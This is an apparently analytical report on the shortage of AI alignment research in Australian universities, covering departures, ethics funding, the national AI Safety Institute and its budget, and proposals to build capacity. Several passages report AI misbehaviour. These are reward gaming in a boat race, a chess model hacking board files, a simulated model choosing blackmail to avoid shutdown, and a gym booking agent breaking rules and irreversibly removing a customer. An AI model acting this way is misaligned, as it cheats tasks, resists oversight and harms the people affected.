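The organiser was a movement builder whose organisation supports people entering AI safety in the two countries, and who wanted the results to help decide what the organisation should do next. A movement builder has good access to a small community, but people who want help are more likely to know the organisation and answer its survey, and the list of barriers may favour problems it could fix. The organiser also warned that errors were likely because they had no training in social science or statistics.

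The survey's biggest limitation here is that it covered people in the region, so it shows what frustrates those who stayed or hadn't yet left. Some of them may leave for these reasons, but researchers who left, such as Leike or Lau, might have given quite different answers.

### The wider move into industry

Universities around the world are losing AI researchers to companies. Schneier and Sanders cite a 2025 study that used nearly seven million papers to model who moves from academia to industry. The most cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move in the following year as researchers ten years in with average citations.

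That ratio doesn't measure how many people leave. If the veterans had a 0.1% chance of moving in a year, the young stars would have a 10% chance, and most of them would still be in academia a year later. But those who leave are the people a new field most needs, because they are at about the stage when a researcher might start a first group.

Larger fields such as computer vision lose people too, but a small field is more likely to disappear from a university. If every academic has a 10% chance of leaving in any year and the university replaces nobody, a field with one academic has a 41% chance of disappearing within five years. A field with six academics has about a 0.5% chance.

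The six-person field can also recover more easily, because the remaining academics can take over a departing colleague's students, argue for a replacement and judge the applicants. When the only alignment academic leaves, the students may have to finish under someone from another field, and nobody in the department has much reason to ask for another alignment researcher. Undergraduates stop hearing about the subject in lectures. If a group like Murfet's produced two relevant master's graduates a year, five years without it would mean ten fewer people who could start an alignment doctorate.

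### Whether departure is the cause

Junior researchers seem to leave mostly because Australia has so few alignment groups. No Australian-trained alignment researcher is known to have turned down a continuing alignment post at home, probably because hardly any such posts have existed. There is also no well-known case of someone returning from a frontier laboratory to start a group. Carroll's career suggests that some researchers will stay if they are paid to work in Australia.

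Hutter and Murfet are different because each already had a senior post and students, so their departures directly caused some of the scarcity. If they had stayed and made alignment their main stated purpose, Australia might well have one or two dedicated groups today.

Hutter and Murfet were among the very few senior people in Australia working on these questions, which may also have encouraged them to leave. Both moved to organisations with more colleagues and more money. Their universities could still have continued work in the area. A university that loses its only computer vision professor will normally advertise for another, because it has students to teach and a research area to maintain. But the ANU no longer has a group dedicated to Hutter's line of work, and Melbourne is not known to have appointed a successor to Murfet. Replacing both researchers would have cost the universities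 roughly what they were already paying in salaries.

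## How AI ethics became the main frame for academic work

Hutter left the ANU for DeepMind in 2019. That year the university launched a large project on AI and human values, led by a philosopher, and the ARC chose a new national centre on the ethics of automated decisions. The fourth proposed cause of the shortage is that programmes like these took posts, students and attention that might otherwise have gone to technical alignment. The programmes are well documented, but there is much less evidence that they displaced technical work.

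### The large investments

In September 2018, four ANU teams pitched for a single award, according to Higher Education Whisperer's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018). The Humanising Machine Intelligence project won, and the ANU promised it over $1.5 million a year for at least three years. Seth Lazar, head of the philosophy school, led a team of philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists. They wanted to know which values people should build into AI, how a democracy should settle disagreements about those values, and how to represent the values so a computer could act on them.

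Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019) proposed eight ethical principles in *Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper from CSIRO's Data61, and asked the public whether they were the right ones. The paper's named reviewers worked in AI, law, philosophy and a hospital. According to Computerworld, the government funded the paper in its May 2018 Budget. The paper's cost and the total spending on CSIRO's wider responsible AI work are unknown, but FST Media put the government's whole commitment to AI at $29.9 million over four years. The industry department released the final national principles later in 2019. They cover wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, contestability and accountability, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues AI ethics principles*.

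The largest investment was the Australian Research Council (ARC) Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). The ARC gave it $31.8 million over seven years, and universities and partner organisations promised another $39.3 million in cash and in kind, according to UNSW (2019). The centre was due to run from 2020 to 2026, but the ARC's *Grant Award View* (2019) now gives its term as August 2020 to August 2027. RMIT University in Melbourne hosts the centre, and eight other universities take part.

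In late 2020 ADM+S sought postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students in computer science, data science, law, economics, sociology, anthropology, ethics, regulatory theory, design, digital communications and critical data studies. Its *Postdoctoral Research Fellows and PhD Scholars, Automated Decision-Making and Society* gives the aim as responsible, ethical and inclusive automated decisions, with a focus on news and media, transport, social services and health.

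### How a frame can shape a field

A frame is a shared idea of what the problem is. People rely on it when they write funding calls, choose assessors, advertise jobs, suggest doctoral topics and decide which experts to consult. The Australian evidence is good for some of these activities and almost absent for others.

The 2019 discussion paper left out some of what alignment researchers study. Dawson and colleagues covered only "narrow AI", which performs a specific function, and wrote that general AI was unlikely by 2030. One of their draft principles was that civilian systems must not be "designed to harm or deceive people". A system that learned to deceive without anyone designing it to would not breach that wording, although under the same principle developers also had to minimise any negative outcomes.

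Narrow systems can be misaligned too. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in July 2026 as assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton described a boat-racing game from 2016. OpenAI's researchers rewarded an AI with points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a lagoon where it could circle forever, crashing and catching fire, and beat every human score without finishing the race. The 2019 paper could have included this case without discussing general AI.

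The government's later consultation, "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia", drew complaints about its wording. The Gradient Institute told the government in 2023 that the consultation paper did not acknowledge the new risks to public safety from frontier models. *Submission to government* (2023), prepared with the AI Safety Melbourne community, objected that the framing underestimated existential risk. These complaints were about regulation, however, and no one has produced a university funding call from these years that invited work on fairness and excluded alignment.

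The evidence is weakest on who assessed the ADM+S bid. The ARC doesn't tell applicants who their assessors were, so outsiders can't check. It classes the grant as humanities, arts and social sciences research, which suggests many of the assessors came from those fields.

Of the eleven fields listed in job advertisements at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), only computer science and data science would normally train someone to do technical alignment. A graduate in 2021 who could write code and was worried about AI would have found some scholarships at ADM+S, but none for alignment.

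RMIT's *PhD Scholarships in Automated Decision-Making* offered seven scholarships and suggested six topics, four of them technical: fairness in search engines, recommender systems that don't flood small tourist destinations with visitors, fair and private route recommendations, and explaining models that nobody understands. The last is close to research on what neural networks have learned. Applicants could also propose their own projects, so a student could have asked to study deception, but they would have needed a supervisor who knew the subject. RMIT's *PhD Scholarship in Automated Decision-Making and Recommender Systems* required a first-class computer science degree and also focused on fairness, explanations and social effects.

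In February 2024, the government appointed 12 experts to advise on transparency, testing and accountability in AI, and the minister praised their expertise in "law, ethics and technology". According to ADM+S, two were its chief investigators, one was an affiliate and one ran a partner organisation. The group included AI researchers such as Toby Walsh and Simon Lucey, but none of the biographies in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* describes work on alignment.

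Still, safety advocates had access to the government. The partner organisation was the Gradient Institute, which had already complained that frontier risks were missing. Another member, CSIRO's chief scientist, represented Australia on the panel for the international report on frontier AI. ADM+S (2024) made a submission to a Senate inquiry on AI that year. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI* records that the charity also gave evidence there and raised loss of control.

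### Three views of the relationship

Hardly anyone in Australia seems to have argued publicly that ethics programmes took posts from alignment. The closest example is *Safe and responsible AI*, a submission to the 2023 consultation by the charity Good Ancestors. The charity worried that the government might be disregarding catastrophic risks, and asked for public funding for AI safety research and an Australian lab to assess and build safe AI. It also wanted the government to deal with algorithmic bias and misinformation. It argued that extreme risks got too little attention, which is compatible with ethics programmes being worth their funding.

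The claim about posts is stronger because it assumes that universities had a roughly fixed amount of money and goodwill for work on AI's risks, and that ethics work received it first.

Others argue that present harms deserve priority. Snoswell (2023), a computer scientist at ADM+S, wrote in *What is 'AI alignment'?* that the alignment framing misses bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers. Snoswell objected that alignment is poorly defined, that AI systems are social as well as technical, and that technologists shouldn't decide which risks and values count. The article said alignment research could be useful but called OpenAI's plan to align a superintelligence "hare-brained".

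Australia had a good local reason to worry about present harms. Under the Robodebt scheme, the government used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. Henry Fraser, a law researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, notes in IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* (2026) that in July 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt recommended regulating the government's automated decisions, and that the government had still not done so. Fraser thinks fairness, accountability and transparency should be central to AI governance. He also wants much more money for Australia's AI Safety Institute, so he does not oppose technical testing.

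Snoswell's point about who decides is a good one, because alignment researchers could succeed completely and still produce a machine that obeys the wrong people. But it is a weak argument against the technical work, since a democratic decision about what a model should value has no effect if developers can't get the model to follow it.

At the launch of the ANU project, Lazar argued that designing values into AI would take progress in philosophy and social science as well as machine learning. An engineer can program the delivery robot described earlier to maximise either the sum of its scores for speed and care or the lower of the two, but can't discover by experiment which rule people ought to want.

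Lazar later won US$1 million (about $1.4 million) from the Templeton World Charity Foundation to study AI agents using both philosophy and computer science, Stone reports in *MINT Secures ~USD1m Grant for Language Model Agents Research*. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor and ADM+S investigator, also treats present harms and frontier risks as parts of one problem. The Ethics Centre says that neglecting the risk of losing control over AI is itself an ethical problem, and complains that the world's alignment researchers would fit in one conference hall.

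The third view is the most convincing about the subject matter, but it doesn't settle whether the two fields compete for posts. Even if philosophy and alignment were perfect complements, a dean might have the budget for only one salary. Normative work also helps with only part of alignment. A philosopher can help decide what goals a model should have, but someone also has to find out whether training gave it those goals.

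### Whether the money would have gone to alignment

The sums were large enough to fund a research group. A lead with two postdoctoral researchers and two students needs about $323,000 a year, based on the costs used earlier for ARC grants.

| Money | Per year | Alignment groups it could have paid for |
|---|---|---|
| ANU, Humanising Machine Intelligence | $1.5 million | 4 or 5 |
| ADM+S, the whole ARC grant | $4.5 million | 14 |
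| ADM+S, computing and data science only | $0.8 million | 2 or 3 |

The last row assumes that the centre split its ARC money evenly among the eleven fields, which it may well not have done. It is still a fairer test than the row above it, because money for sociologists and lawyers would not have paid for anyone to analyse neural networks. Nor would Lazar's $1 million ARC fellowship, which the MINT Lab says is for the political philosophy of AI.

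Even the computing money would probably not have gone to alignment. If the ADM+S bid had failed, the ARC could have given the grant to another centre in any discipline. An alignment centre on that scale would have needed senior researchers at several universities. In 2019 Australia had Vamplew, Dazeley and Foale in Victoria, and Hutter, who was leaving. Murfet's preprint applying singular learning theory to deep learning came out a year later. More than half of the centre's $71.1 million came from universities and partners such as the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the Red Cross and Volvo. These partners had obvious reasons to care about media, social services and transport, but no obvious reason to fund research on AI deception.

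The ANU is a better example of displacement. The university funded Humanising Machine Intelligence with its own money, and the project's question about how to represent values for a computer was already close to alignment. In 2018, the year of the pitch night, Hutter postponed PhD scholarships and a postdoctoral position. One postdoctoral researcher and one student would have cost about $162,000 a year, or 11% of what the ANU then promised to the project.

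But nobody has published the reason for that postponement, and the award was for work across disciplines. If Lazar's team had lost, one of the other three would have got the money, and none of them is known to have proposed alignment work. The ANU could also have replaced Hutter without much new money, regardless of how much it spent on philosophy.

Other countries invested in AI ethics just as early. Dawson and colleagues list Canada's AI & Society programme, announced in November 2017, and Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, announced a year later. Both countries now help to fund alignment research through the Alignment Project, and Canada has alignment researchers at Mila. These are only two countries, and both have more AI research than Australia, but they count against the idea that ethics programmes crowd out alignment research.

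### What the technical departments chose

Most computer scientists in Australian universities never depended on funding for AI ethics. They could have used their own grants to work on alignment, but most chose other subjects. Lucey, who directs the machine learning institute at Adelaide, has a background in computer vision, autonomous vehicles and robotics. These fields had established conferences and customers long before there were scholarships in responsible AI.

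Publishing probably mattered too. Doctoral students need papers, and reviewers at the main AI conferences favour methods shown to work or theories that explain something already observed. In 2019 a student could show that a new vision model labelled more images correctly than the last one, but a student who wanted to stop a future system from deceiving its trainers had no such system to test. Anyone can now run experiments on models that can tell when they are being tested, but people who chose their specialities in 2019 are already supervising students.

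ADM+S members' recent grants fit this account. Members are on nine Discovery Projects for 2026 (ADM+S, 2025). Seven are social science or humanities projects, on subjects including free-to-air television and informal sperm donation. The two technical projects are about commonsense reasoning and about stopping language models from stating falsehoods, with a focus on checking news. The second is at least close to alignment. So even the computer scientists with the closest ties to the ethics frame were free to propose technical work on how models fail, as some of them did.

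The centre has also helped alignment in small ways. It employed Liam Carroll before the Gradient Institute did. For the centre's second phase, the University of Melbourne advertised for a postdoctoral researcher on the risks of generative AI to critical services, which is safety work by most definitions.

A weaker version of the displacement claim may still be true. A vice-chancellor who wondered in 2021 whether the university was doing enough about AI's risks could point to a $71 million national centre, which would have reduced the pressure to create an alignment post without diverting any funding. This is a plausible guess, but no hiring committee's records or dean's account confirms it.

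### The Australian AI Safety Forum

The two groups first met on a large scale at the Australian AI Safety Forum in Sydney on 7 and 8 November 2024. According to the Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*, Murfet and Weatherall both helped organise the forum, with Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors and others, and a deputy secretary of the industry department opened it. The University of Sydney's engineering and arts faculties supported it, as did Open Philanthropy, an American funder.

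*Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (Nickels, 2024) lists Hutter, Lazar and Ryan Kidd of MATS among the speakers and Snoswell among the ADM+S members who took part. Sixteen months earlier Snoswell had written that the alignment framing wasn't helpful. Weatherall said the introductory talks were meant to give people from very different disciplines common ground.

The speakers also reflected the shortage, since most of the ethics researchers had university posts in Australia while the best-known alignment researchers had left or were about to. Lazar had a job and a research group in Canberra. The programme listed Hutter under the ANU too, but he and Kidd both worked overseas, and Murfet would leave the University of Melbourne within months.

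The second forum, on 7 and 8 July 2026, covered both sets of concerns again. The Gradient Institute said people didn't need to be technical researchers to contribute and that one purpose of the forum was to "surface disagreement". A software engineer who attended wrote in *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum* that participants argued about timelines, priorities and the scale of particular risks.

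Some of the technical work there was quite close to alignment. Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, gave an AI agent a fixed budget and told it to build a successor with "improved character", then gave each successor the same task for several generations. The researchers measured traits such as warmth and assertiveness, which appeared to settle at fairly sensible levels. The academic speakers in the engineer's account talked about how to evaluate agents over long tasks and about AI services sold to criminals. The account covers only some of the sessions, but the experiment it describes that was closest to alignment came from outside the universities.

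In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) reports that Kate Conroy, the philosopher who heads Australia's AI Safety Institute, told a forum that the institute would address both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially harms to vulnerable people.

### How officials spoke in 2026

Charlton's speech at the second forum differed greatly from the 2019 discussion paper. He divided AI safety into near-term and long-term concerns. The near-term concerns covered children's safety, surveillance at work and fair automated decisions, and the long-term ones covered new risks from frontier systems, "above all, misalignment". He said neither should crowd out the other.

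Besides the boat race, Charlton described a model that was losing to a strong chess program and hacked the files that stored the positions of the pieces. He also cited a test in which a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and chose blackmail in 96% of trials. He made clear that this test was a deliberately engineered simulation. *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*, Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young's news agency report of the speech, began with the hacking and blackmail.

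The security agencies changed their language too. On 1 May the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and intelligence agency, issued guidance on AI agents with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. On 24 July it warned organisations about OpenAI models that had accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

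The Australian Signals Directorate made its clearest statement on misalignment on 11 August, about a case at an Australian gym. An AI assistant had changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo the removal. The directorate said the case showed the risk of "goal misalignment", and explained that agents may find loopholes that achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended. It has also published an alert called *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*.

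The gym case also weakens Snoswell's 2023 claim that alignment research tends to focus on hypothetical future systems, because the agent caused a small but real harm to a customer who had never used the assistant. An ethicist would ask who was accountable to that customer, while an alignment researcher would ask why the agent treated the removal as acceptable.

Official language has only partly changed. *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported the directorate's warning that hackers and foreign governments were using AI to attack faster and on a larger scale, which is misuse rather than misalignment. Ministers' joint list of "AI safety priorities" in 2026 consisted of online duties of care, privacy law, workplace safety, consumer protection and rules for automated decisions. Fraser thought the name was an awkward fit for these mostly old policies.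 A search of government documents for "AI safety" would now find much of the ethics agenda.

The two research projects Charlton announced are based outside universities. In one, the Gradient Institute is working with Australia's AI Safety Institute on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. CSIRO leads the other, which Charlton called an alignment project. It studies how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems.

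## Proposals to build technical capacity in Australia

Australia's AI Safety Institute is involved in both research projects that Charlton announced. Most proposals for building technical capacity in Australia concern the institute, usually how much more money it should get. People have proposed much less for universities, mostly in vague terms.

### Australia's AI Safety Institute

The institute began work in mid-2026 as part of the industry department. It tests new AI models and applications, helps regulators and other agencies respond to risks and harms, and tries to shape the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests. It is not a regulator. Charlton said in July that it had started testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month.

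Kate Conroy started as the institute's first general manager in May 2026 (ABC News, 2026). Conroy is a philosopher who also leads the Royal Australian Air Force's work on responsible AI, and helped introduce its first AI system to run live on an aircraft. The ABC pointed out that the government had put an ethics specialist in charge instead of a conventional technical specialist. Six months earlier, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland had asked for a leader focused on frontier AI safety, with "credibility in Silicon Valley", according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS).

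The institute's other hires partly meet Noetel's request. Charlton said the team included people who had worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and that Professor Paul Salmon would join in July to lead research on safety science.

According to *Join the Founding Team*, a Good Ancestors guide (Freeman, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), applicants for the first jobs had to be Australian citizens but could work from anywhere in the country. Research scientists needed at least three years of empirical research and some experience of evaluating frontier systems, although the guide encouraged people who had worked only on open-weight models to apply. If the citizenship rule covered everyone, the recruits from DeepMind and the UK institute are Australians, and some of them presumably moved back for the job. That would be a small but useful sign that Australian researchers overseas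 will return for suitable jobs.

The institute and its UK partners are supporting CSIRO's alignment project on human oversight. Charlton expected some results by the end of 2026. Oversight is hard partly because a capable system can do more work than people have time to check. If an agent makes 10,000 changes to a company's software in a day, ten of them dishonest, a person who inspects 100 at random has a 90% chance of seeing none of the ten.

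### The institute's budget

The institute's budget is $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to the Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the same total in a table for the Senate. Some other published figures differ slightly.

| Financial year | Budget |
|---|---|
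| 2025–26 | $3.6 million |
| 2026–27 | $10.5 million |
| 2027–28 | $7.8 million |
| 2028–29 | $8.0 million |

These four amounts add up to $29.9 million because of rounding, which probably explains why the ABC and other outlets use that figure. The $7.5 million a year that some people quote is the four-year average. Weatherall gives $29.4 million, which matches neither the total nor the yearly amounts and may be a mistake.

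Funding falls by about a quarter after 2026–27, which the average does not show. An institute that spent its whole 2026–27 budget on staff would have to cut staff the next year. It could avoid this by spending some of that budget on equipment and other one-off costs.

### Why a testing body does not create university posts

None of the institute's three tasks requires it to fund universities, and the budget measure gives all the money to the department. Charlton called the institute "a national testing capability". The institute says it will support outside research as well as do its own, so it could pay a university team to test a model. But a testing contract may last only a few months and end with a report to the government. A university could fulfil it without creating a continuing post, and a doctoral student might not be able to publish results about a model that a company had shared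 in confidence.

The institute could also take people universities need. It advertised for research scientists and engineers at $122,000 to $173,000 a year, while the Australian Research Council (ARC) assumed $97,000 for an early-career researcher in 2023. A postdoctoral researcher with the right experience could therefore get a pay rise of 25% or more without leaving the country or ever having to apply for a grant.

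Even a small institute could make a difference in such a small field. A scientist in the middle of that pay range costs about $192,000 a year, including superannuation and other costs. If the institute spent three-quarters of its ongoing budget on staff at that rate, it would employ about 30 people. Even ten technical researchers would outnumber the alignment researchers at any Australian university. Freeman and colleagues warned that there was less local talent than applicants might think, and that technology companies and overseas nonprofits were already competing for it.

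Applicants whom the institute judged suitable but did not hire could go on a list for up to 18 months, and other agencies could recruit from it. On 10 November 2026 the prime minister announced a new AI safety regulator and independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The checks will need staff, so other agencies may soon want the same people as the institute.

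The citizenship rule limits this competition because many doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in Australia are not citizens. Universities can still recruit them, but they have one fewer reason to stay in Australia afterwards. Leike and Everitt, who came to the ANU from Europe, would probably not have been eligible.

The institute could plausibly help universities in the long run. Respondents to the survey of career barriers complained most, by a narrow margin, about the lack of well-paid local safety jobs. Students are more likely to start an alignment doctorate if they expect to find a job afterwards, and their applications give universities a reason to hire supervisors. Staff can also hold positions at both the institute and a university. Conroy has adjunct posts at the Queensland University of Technology and the University of Queensland, according to *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, a speaker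 biography from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. An adjunct may be able to help supervise a student, but can't replace a group leader in a continuing position.

### Proposals for a larger institute

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament from Western Australia, has made the most ambitious funding proposal. In *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* (Chaney, 2025), she called for an independent, well-resourced institute modelled on the UK's. The UK spent £66 million a year on its institute and paid high salaries to compete with industry for experts. The Australian government announced its own institute in November 2025, the same month as Chaney's proposal, but put it inside a department.

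In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Chaney then defined "well resourced" as funding of up to $100 million a year. This is nearly 13 times the institute's ongoing budget but only about 0.014% of the $735 billion federal budget.

| Institute | Reported budget | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.8 million over four years | $7.5 million |
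| Canada | $50 million over five years | $10 million |
| Singapore | $11 million a year | $11 million |
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | $132 million |

The Canadian and Singaporean figures come from Weatherall and are in Australian dollars. The British figure is converted at an assumed rate of two Australian dollars to the pound. AAP's *AI on a budget* puts the British budget at $120 million a year, which would explain Chaney's statement that the UK institute gets 16 times as much funding as Australia's.

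Chaney's main argument is that better funding would give the institute more access to AI models. The British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model early, but Australia had no opportunity to, and Chaney doubts that an underfunded institute could have contributed much anyway. The other arguments are economic. Companies that test and certify AI tend to gather where oversight is credible, and a government with good technical advice is less likely to regulate too heavily out of caution. Chaney cites an estimate that AI could add up to $115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, but that figure covers AI as a whole and does little to show how much of the gain depends on the institute.

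The argument about access is only partly convincing. The UK also started earlier and built a reputation, and Australia could not be sure of buying the same treatment in 2026. Anthropic has already agreed to share findings and take part in joint evaluations with the Australian institute at its present size. But shared findings are only useful if there are enough people to read them, and Toby Walsh of UNSW told the ABC that the institute's funding would make it hard to give meaningful support and advice.

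For universities, the main objection to Chaney's proposal is that it would fund government research jobs before there were enough people to fill them. A much larger institute could hire nearly everyone in Australia who might otherwise lead an alignment group. It would do more good if it also copied the British institute's funding of academic research through the Alignment Project. Chaney's proposal includes no money for this.

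Good Ancestors' late-2025 survey gives a much lower minimum. According to Cyber Daily, more than half of the 139 professionals surveyed said they would not take a job at the institute if its funding was below $10 million a year. The institute's funding reaches that level in only one of its first four years.

People often take jobs they have told a survey they would refuse, and the institute did recruit staff with experience at leading organisations. The respondents also worked in or near the field, so they stood to gain from a bigger budget. But the threshold makes sense as a worry about job security, since someone thinking of leaving a post in London would want to know that the institute could still pay for research in three years.

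A larger budget has some support in parliament and among researchers. AAP reports that Senator David Pocock questioned the modest funding at a Senate hearing, and Weatherall writes that people at the July forum strongly supported a significantly higher budget.

### Money that universities could win

There is no known costed public plan for alignment professorships, a university alignment centre or an Australian alignment grant round. The closest is probably Good Ancestors' 2023 request for public funding for AI safety research and an Australian laboratory, which did not specify that either should be at a university. Advocates may have focused on the government institute because other countries had one. By November 2025, as Chaney pointed out, every other member of the international network except Kenya had set up an institute.

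The government has offered universities more money for commercial AI. *Australian government sets aside $50 million for 'AI Accelerator' funding round* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that the 2027 round of the Cooperative Research Centres program will provide about $50 million for at least one centre devoted to AI commercialisation. These centres can run for three to ten years, long enough for a doctoral student to finish and a postdoctoral researcher to become a group leader. An earlier round offered up to $20 million for shorter AI projects. The two rounds total up to about $70 million, more than twice what the safety institute gets over four years.

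A bid must include at least three Australian companies and two research organisations. It must also address the government's priorities, which include solving problems in healthcare, agriculture, energy and manufacturing, helping Australian AI companies compete abroad, and building Australian AI models.

An alignment group could fit inside such a centre, though it probably couldn't lead one. One of the priorities is core AI technology that works across many sectors, which would include a reliable way to detect when an agent is cheating. Anyone who builds an Australian model will also have to make it do what they intended. But the companies would help decide what the centre worked on, and a mining company would rather pay for an agent that schedules trucks properly than for a study of whether future agents will deceive their overseers. The group might then drift from its main stated purpose,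 as the Federation and Deakin researchers' work did when their funding came from other projects.

The 2026–27 budget redirected about $800 million in uncommitted university funding from Australia's Economic Accelerator and wound up the Trailblazer Universities Program, worth about $86 million, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *A starting point, not a solution*. A university that has just lost research income may be reluctant to create a post in a new field. The same budget confirmed funding for Australia to join Horizon Europe, the European Union's research fund, if the two sides agree on a treaty. Joining would let Australian researchers apply to assessors in countries with more alignment specialists, but they would need collaborators there and would face much stronger competition.

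Shared compute has more supporters than any other proposal to help researchers directly. Weatherall cites an assessment by the Tech Policy Design Institute that Australia needs to secure computing power for research and public interest work. Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher at the University of Queensland, told ACS that the safety institute would need computing resources to probe frontier systems. Neither gave a cost. The safety institute might help academics most by sharing its machines and its access to unreleased models, since national supercomputers can't provide that access. But compute alone doesn't supply researchers to use it, as the ANU's experience with Gadi suggests.

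### The local training course

AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, a small community organisation, made a far cheaper proposal in late 2024. Its director, Yanni Kyriacos, asked donors for US$14,901 (about $23,000 at the time) to start the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA). TARA would teach the machine learning techniques that alignment researchers use to software engineers and postgraduate students who could already program.

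TARA's curriculum came from ARENA, a selective programme overseas that requires participants to relocate and take time off work. The Australian version was to run part time for 13 weeks from February 2025. Participants would study alone for three or four hours during the week, then meet on Saturday in Sydney, Melbourne or Brisbane to program in pairs for six to eight hours. Flying everyone to one place and housing them would have cost five to ten times as much.

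| Item | Budget (US$) |
|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | 5,915 |
| Room hire, if universities didn't lend rooms | 3,380 |
| Food on Saturdays | 3,169 |
| Cloud computing | 2,438 |

The course recruited 21 participants and a teaching assistant, slightly short of its target of 25. At the planned budget, that comes to about $1,100 per person. Kyriacos wanted at least 80% of them to finish, more than a quarter of the final projects to be publishable, and more than half the participants to move into AI safety jobs within a year. It is unclear how many did so, and the last target was very ambitious for a course of this length.

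TARA provides an entry point that Australia lacked, and a little of the mentoring that technical people in the career survey said they needed most. Each group of up to six would get about an hour and a half of a teaching assistant's time a week. The course takes 130 to 195 hours, roughly 2% to 3% of the 6,000 or so that a doctorate takes.

A graduate of the course would therefore still need a supervisor and would struggle to find one in Australia. Kyriacos hoped that some graduates would work at the government's institute, but the institute later asked for at least three years' research experience for its scientists, so the course alone would not have qualified them. The best graduates might well apply next to MATS in Berkeley, whose leader, Ryan Kidd, was one of the organisation's advisers. The course could then add to the number of Australians working on alignment overseas but not in Australia.

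In early 2025, Kyriacos warned in *Year 2 Funding Proposal* that the organisation would have to rely entirely on volunteers unless it found US$121,070 within two months. A grant from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund had paid for a full-time director since May 2024, but it was due to end in May 2025, around when TARA's first participants would finish.

Of the US$121,070, US$96,000 (about $150,000) would have paid the director's salary, and the rest would have paid for marketing and events. The salary was more than many lecturers earn, but Kyriacos, the only employee, had earned $160,000 in a corporate job three years earlier and was supporting a family. In ten months the organisation had attracted more than 350 people to meetups in six cities, held a careers conference and opened the Sydney AI Safety Hub, a shared office that also depended on short-term funding.

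It is unclear whether the appeal succeeded. If funding for one director's salary runs out, the country's training course, careers conference and shared office are all at risk, and the remaining volunteers will probably find it hard to teach a technical course every Saturday. A university could more easily run a similar course as an ordinary master's subject, because it already has rooms, administrators and lecturers whose pay does not depend on an appeal.

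### What happened when Canada funded academics

Canada provides a rough test of whether dedicated money creates university groups. Its government divided the work of its AI safety institute, giving CIFAR an academic research programme to run independently. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reports that the institute contributed up to C$1 million through CIFAR for Canadian projects in the Alignment Project. In March 2026, CIFAR announced further awards, worth over C$1 million in total, for research on the social and technical challenges of AI safety.

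These sums are small. C$1 million is less than one and a half average Discovery Projects grants, since the Canadian and Australian dollars are close in value. But the money went to Canada, which already had Mila, other strong AI institutes and a national programme of AI chairs through which CIFAR supported professors.

Bei Jiang's project on rare failures in language models is an example of what such grants can fund. Jiang already worked at the University of Alberta, so the university didn't have to create a post. The project can therefore start at once, but it may end when the grant does.

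So far, the Canadian money seems to have funded alignment projects by existing academics. It is too early to tell whether any of them will build dedicated groups, since CIFAR announced the awards only in February and March 2026. A new continuing post in alignment at a university that had none before would be better evidence of new capacity. Even that would be hard to attribute to C$1 million, given how much Canada had already spent on AI research.

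Canada's example is useful to Australia because it doesn't require a budget as large as Britain's. Canada's institute gets only about $2.5 million a year more than Australia's. The more important difference is that it also funds academics. Grants of a few hundred thousand dollars might persuade some Australian academics to try working on an alignment problem, and a few might then stay in the field.

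### What one university group would cost

Suppose an Australian university sets up a group with a lead, two postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students. The lead earns $165,000, the middle of the range from lecturer to full professor, and the university adds 30% for superannuation and other costs. Each year the group runs one large study of a trillion-parameter model, one study of small models and one study that uses paid queries.

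| Item | Per year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | $214,500 | $1,072,500 |
| Two postdoctoral researchers | $253,400 | $1,267,000 |
| Two student stipends | $70,000 | $350,000 |
| Compute and queries | $75,200 | $376,000 |
| Travel and other expenses | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $643,100 | $3,215,500 |

This estimate relies on assumptions and leaves out offices and administration. It uses the ARC's 2023 salary for the postdoctoral researchers. If their pay rises by 3% a year from that level and the group runs from 2027 to 2031, they will cost about $250,000 more. A group that skipped the large studies would save $352,000.

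The university would normally pay the lead's salary. If it was going to hire a machine learning lecturer anyway, choosing one who works on alignment would add nothing to its salary bill. The other costs come to about $2.1 million, the value of three average Discovery Projects grants. Even a lead who won two grants, the maximum, would need roughly another $700,000 from other sources.

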